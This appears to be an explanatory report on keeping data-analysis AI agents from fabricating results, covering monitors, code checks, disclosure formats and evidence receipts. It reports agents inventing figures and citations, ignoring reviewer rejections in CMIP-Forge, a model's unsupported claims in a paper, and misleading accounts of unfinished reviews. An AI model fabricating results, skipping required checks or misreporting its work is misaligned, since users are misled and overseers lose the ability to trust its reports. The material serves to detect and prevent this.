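The weakest agents gained the most. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and the fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

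On average, the Monitor made 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Most of those calls reviewed steps, since the final checks need at most one call. The Monitor's model was also stronger than any of the agents' models, so part of the gain may come from its advice rather than the checks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### False vetoes and truncated data

Kaynar and colleagues first tried asking a language model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, so they moved most of the checking into code, which compares values instead of judging whether an answer sounds right.

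The code made mistakes too. Its recompute check handles only simple sums, averages and counts, so it vetoed some correct answers that needed a further calculation. If a user wanted the total for orders.csv in another currency, for example, the code might compare the answer with the unconverted total of 800 and reject a correct figure. The Monitor limits the effect of these mistakes by letting the agent revise its answer and submit it again.

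With version B, the agent adds 120, 80 and 200 and reports 400. The recompute check passes because it adds the same three numbers. The grounding check also passes, because the figure comes from the rows the agent received. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the Monitor never acted, because it starts reviewing steps only after an error.

Giving the Monitor the same outside figure that step 7 needs would fix this. If it had the expected count of six rows, it could flag any total based on three, even if the arithmetic was correct.

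### Other uses of the tool record

Tracing works for references as well as for numbers. In one literature review by an Earth-science agent, seven of the 21 cited DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) had not appeared in any of the agent's search results. The group's software now checks every DOI against the sources the agent retrieved.

The tool record can also show that the agent never opened a file or never used its data. One agent retrieved the same temperature data five times without calculating anything from it, so the group now fails any run with three or more retrievals and no calculated statistics. For orders.csv, a basic rule would hold back any revenue figure until the record shows a successful read of the file.

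Reviewers detect faults less accurately when they see only the finished text. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated reviewer had to detect faults that researchers had planted in scientific work. Its accuracy was 55% when it saw only the paper and 82% when it also had the code and the logs.

### A ban on synthetic stand-ins

A stand-in is data that a program makes up when it can't get the real data. Early in the development of one of the Earth-science systems, its tools invented climate averages and lookup tables, labelled them as highly reliable and cited real datasets that had not supplied the figures. The group now bans stand-ins. A tool that can't reach its source must return a failure that names what is missing.

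Banning stand-in data outright makes sense because it passes so many other checks. Suppose a program can't open version A and instead creates six orders with random revenue between 80 and 200. The table has the right columns, types, ranges and row count. If the program prints the total, that figure also passes the Monitor's grounding and recompute checks. A control total would almost certainly expose the fake, but only if the sender supplied one.

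*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-research system that enforces part of the ban. Before the system runs any code written by the agent, a checker analyses the code's structure and blocks it if a variable named like climate-model output, such as "mpi_sst", gets its values from a random-number generator. The researchers added this rule after the random-number incidents described earlier, and it has since blocked code in real use.

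Much like the eight steps, the checker blocks some operations and only warns about others. It blocks image-processing filters on maps of climate data because they measure change per grid cell instead of per kilometre. It only warns about averages that give every grid cell equal weight, even though cells near the poles cover less area.

An agent could evade a rule based on variable names by accident, just by calling the same random numbers "x". Blocking all random numbers would be too strict, because simulations and many statistical tests need them. A version for sales data would need its own list of protected names, such as "revenue", and a separate rule for figures that the agent typed into the code. Pantiukhin and colleagues don't report how many fabrications the checker misses or how often it blocks sound code.

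### Keeping the agent from skipping the checks

Putting the eight steps in a fixed loading tool is safer than asking the model to write them afresh each time. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a hydrology study in which models solved about 5% of the tasks on the first attempt when they wrote their own analysis code, and about 82% when they could use only validated tools. The difference is very large, though the study had just seven tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable.

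The agent also shouldn't be able to ignore a failed check. In CMIP-Forge, two other models review the agent's work and can accept it, ask for changes or reject it. In four of the seven published case studies, the agent acknowledged a request for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. In a fifth, it sent the reviewers a few import commands and a comment instead of its analysis. Both reviewers rejected this, but the agent went straight on to its final answer.

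Pantiukhin and colleagues say that the figures in the fifth case came from real calculations earlier in the session, so skipping the review did no known harm there. They also found that reviewers sometimes agreed on a false criticism and persuaded the agent to change correct code. A failed hash check or a missing column is much harder to dispute, so the software that runs the agent can enforce the stop itself and withhold any total.

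## What should an answer say first when the file could not be read?

When a check stops the analysis, the user needs to know what went wrong before reading the rest of the reply. An upfront disclosure tells the user, at the start of the answer, what the model read, what it did not read, and what the answer is based on. It should cover five points, shown here for version A of orders.csv, which will not open.

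| Point to cover | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The file tried | "I tried to open orders.csv, which you uploaded today." |
| What the model did and did not read | "I couldn't read any of its contents." |
| The error or missing variable | "The file isn't valid UTF-8 text, so loading stopped." |
| What this rules out | "I can't give total revenue or compare the regions." |
| What the user can do next | "Please export the file again or paste the rows here." |

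The file name matters because an agent may have opened a similar file by mistake. The fourth point is easy to leave out, but it helps because many users won't know what an encoding error means for their question. For version D, which has no revenue column, this point also covers what is still possible, such as counting the orders in each region.

All this fits in two or three sentences, and brevity helps because people tire of warnings. According to release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI responded to user feedback in March 2026 by making GPT-5.3 Instant give fewer unnecessary caveats. If a model adds a general warning to every reply, users are more likely to skip the warning about a failed read.

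### Clear and misleading answers

Version B appears twice in this table because it stops after order 3 without an error. In the first case, the sender has told the model to expect six orders. In the second, the model has no order count from outside the file.

| Version | Clear answer | Misleading answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | "I couldn't open orders.csv because its text is scrambled. I have no revenue figures, so I can't give a total or compare the regions. Please export the file again." | "Total revenue was 742, with North ahead. Results may vary with data quality." |
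| B, six orders expected | "orders.csv contains only three of the six orders. I can't give total revenue or say which region leads. The three orders add up to 400. Please send the complete file." | "Total revenue was 400, and North brought in 80% of it." |
| B, no outside figure | "orders.csv contains three orders, and I can't confirm that these are all of them. If they are, total revenue is 400, with North ahead by 320 to 80." | "I checked the complete file. Total revenue was 400." |
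| D | "orders.csv has no revenue column, so I can't calculate revenue. Each region has three orders. If another file lists the order values, please send it." | "Based on the available data, the total is 21, and South leads." |

The misleading answer for version A includes the caveat "Results may vary with data quality," but the same sentence could follow a correct analysis of the intact file, so a reader can't tell from it that the model read no values. A reader can learn of the failure only from a caveat that would be false if the file had loaded correctly, such as "I couldn't open orders.csv."

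### Why the disclosure belongs before the result

The answer should open by saying that the file could not be read, because a reader who sees a total first may copy it into a message before reaching the warning. An email preview may also show only the opening line. The order can also affect what the model writes, since each new word depends on the words before it. If a model has already written "Total revenue was 742", a later statement that it never read the file would contradict that total. Starting with the failed read should make an invented total less likely, though this is an inference from how models work and not a measured effect.

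A company can test where to put the disclosure by giving half its staff a report with the disclosure at the top and the other half the same report with it at the bottom. It should then ask whether they noticed the warning and whether they would put the total in a budget. The second question matters more, because people may notice a warning and use the figure anyway.

If another program reads the answer, the output format needs a place for the disclosure. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. The models had to fill in an answer, a confidence score and a list of evidence files. None of them abstained, but the form required an answer and the scoring had no category for abstention. A better format for version A would be:

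```json
{
  "status": "failed",
  "file": "orders.csv",
  "rows_read": 0,
  "problem": "invalid text encoding",
  "total": null,
  "next_step": "Export the file again"
}
```

The total is null (no value) because a program would treat 0 as a real result. The software itself should set the total to null whenever the status is "failed", because the fields in a model's answer may contradict each other, as Claude's did in Vohra's test.

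### Keeping the disclosure in exported files

People often forward a report without the conversation that produced it, so the disclosure has to be in the report too. It should appear above the first result and in the title of any chart that uses incomplete data, such as "Revenue by region, 3 of 6 orders". People paste charts into slides as images, and a warning elsewhere in the report won't go with them.

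In a spreadsheet, the disclosure should be on the same sheet as the figures. A separate notes sheet is lost if somebody saves the workbook as CSV, which holds only one sheet. If the model couldn't calculate a total, the cell should contain the error value #N/A, not a blank or a zero. Excel's SUM function ignores blank cells, so a company-wide total would leave out the missing figure without warning. With #N/A in the cell, that total also shows an error.

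CSV files are harder because the format has no place for comments. A warning line at the top could make a parser mistake it for the header, which would create a new malformed file. An extra column is safer:

```
region,revenue,orders_read
North,320,3 of 6
South,80,3 of 6
```

The column stays with the data even if somebody renames the file or gives it to another agent. Writing "3/6" instead would be a mistake, because Excel may turn it into a date.

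### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduces the current version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. This version groups the guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that claims to have analysed orders.csv without opening it therefore breaks the standard, even if its total is right.

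Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed, then ask whether the user will pay the fee. A model that can't open version A is in a similar position, and it should also admit the failure first and then offer a next step.

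OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two changes from an earlier update, in August 2026, that also apply to missing columns: a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. A request for total revenue from version D rests on the false premise that the file has revenue figures.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to the flight-fee example, since few people would defend inventing a death. Version B would be a more useful example because the model has real figures and a believable total.

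thezvi also regrets that OpenAI stopped separating misaligned goals from execution errors in its list of risks. The current list puts both under failures that originate with the model. The distinction is useful for data files. Losing a row by accident is an execution error, while hiding a known gap might reflect a misaligned goal, and a better parser would fix only the first.

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's equivalent document for its general-access models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Testing a reply against a standard of character is less direct than testing it against a rule, because the tester has to judge what an honest and careful analyst would do. Both approaches should produce the same reply for version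 A. They are more likely to produce different replies for version B, where the model has to check whether three orders is the right number without any visible failure to prompt it.

Neither document is evidence of how models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude and promises to report departures from the constitution in its system cards. In OverclaimBench, both companies' models often gave misleading accounts of reviews they had not completed.

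### When a labelled guess helps

People disagree about whether a model should offer anything else after disclosing that it could not read the file. Some would rule out estimates altogether, because once someone copies a figure without its label, readers will take it for a finding. Others argue that general advice is useful as long as the model keeps it clearly separate from the data. TrustDABench takes a middle position, giving half credit to a reply that discloses the problem and then speculates. The better policy depends on what the user will do with the answer.

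Suppose a user uploads version A and asks for a monthly sales report to use as a template. The layout doesn't depend on the values, so refusing to write it would help nobody. The model can disclose that it couldn't open the file and then write:

```
Total revenue: [not available: orders.csv did not open]
Leading region: [not available]
Suggested comparison: the same month last year
```

The comparison is general advice that nobody could mistake for a result. The model should mark the other lines as gaps instead of filling them with sample figures, because "Total revenue: 750" could easily end up in the finished report.

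Suppose a manager has to decide today whether to close the South region and has only version B. North's misleading 80% share makes closing South look sensible. Calling that figure a rough estimate wouldn't make it more accurate, and the manager might still act on it, so the people who would rule out estimates are right in this case.

The model can still help by working out which figure the manager needs. For instance, if South costs 200 to run, the manager has to find out whether its revenue is above or below 200. Somebody may be able to look that up in the sales system even though the export is broken.

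An estimate can be reasonable when the user supplies the assumption behind it. In another example from the Model Spec, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) describes, a model helps a user compare job offers. The model may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. For version D, a model could write, "You told me that orders average 130, so six orders would bring in 780. The 130 doesn't come from orders.csv." The user can then change the 130 or ignore the estimate.

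The user should also decide whether to go ahead with incomplete data. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells its models to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat a prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. An agent makes that mistake if it skips the faulty row in version C because the user would probably agree.

### Linking each statement to its evidence

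A disclosure at the top covers the answer as a whole, but one answer can mix supported and unsupported statements. Sánchez proposes giving every claim a receipt, which is a link to the specific evidence behind it that somebody else can check. A citation is weaker because the model can cite orders.csv for a figure that isn't in the file. These are possible receipts for a report on version B:

| Statement | Columns | Rows | Calculation |
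| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The three orders add up to 400." | revenue | Orders 1–3, of six expected | 120 + 80 + 200 |
| "North leads by 320 to 80 in these orders." | region, revenue | Orders 1–3, of six expected | 120 + 200, against 80 |
| "Demand in the South is weakening." | None | None | None |

The row counts show that the first two statements cover half the expected orders. The third has no evidence behind it, so the model should delete it or move it to a section of general remarks. Including column names would expose the substitution in version D, because the receipt for "total revenue is 21" would list order_id as its source.

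Sánchez argues that a receipt is useful only if the reader can open the cited document and run the software that produced the receipt. If the receipt gives a path to a temporary folder in the model's sandbox, the reader can't open the file once the sandbox closes. The reader could still open a saved copy of the file, provided with its hash.

Sánchez gives an example of why checking a few figures isn't enough. While helping to prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables from the results files. In the same responses, it made three unsupported claims about the paper's design, including that the paper had no test with long chains of reasoning. A reader couldn't tell from the tone which parts were unsupported. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, after which the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case,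 and the model also generated the admission, so the evidence is in the documents Sánchez checked.

A model's confidence score is no substitute for supporting evidence. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a usable confidence score, and 120 of these (72%) had a score of at least 80 out of 100. That share falls to about half under a provisional rescoring that accepts more ways of writing a correct answer. How well confidence matched accuracy also varied by model. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 98.5 but got 82.9% of the questions right. Fable 5's most confident answers were nearly well calibrated, with an average confidence of 94.5 and an accuracy of 94.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 41 questions and its author also reviewed the grading.

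### Checking the disclosure against the tool record

A model can also be wrong about what it read. It might report that it loaded all six orders after loading three, or blame a password when the real fault was the encoding. The software should therefore fill in the factual part of the disclosure from the tool record, and the model should write only the explanation and the next step. For version B without an outside figure, the software could supply:

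```
File tried:     orders.csv (59 bytes)
Rows loaded:    3
Rows expected:  unknown
Columns found:  order_id, region, revenue
Error:          none
```

The software can then compare the model's text with these lines. If the model writes "all six orders" or "the complete file", the software can hold back the answer, because the record shows three rows and no expected row count.

The record has to include row counts as well as errors, because code that catches every error may log none of them. The software should treat zero rows as a failed read unless the sender has confirmed that the file is meant to be empty.

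Even an accurate record shows only what the tools returned. A model could receive all six orders as text and still leave one out of its sum. The disclosure of six rows would be correct, and nobody would find the error without checking the receipt for the total.
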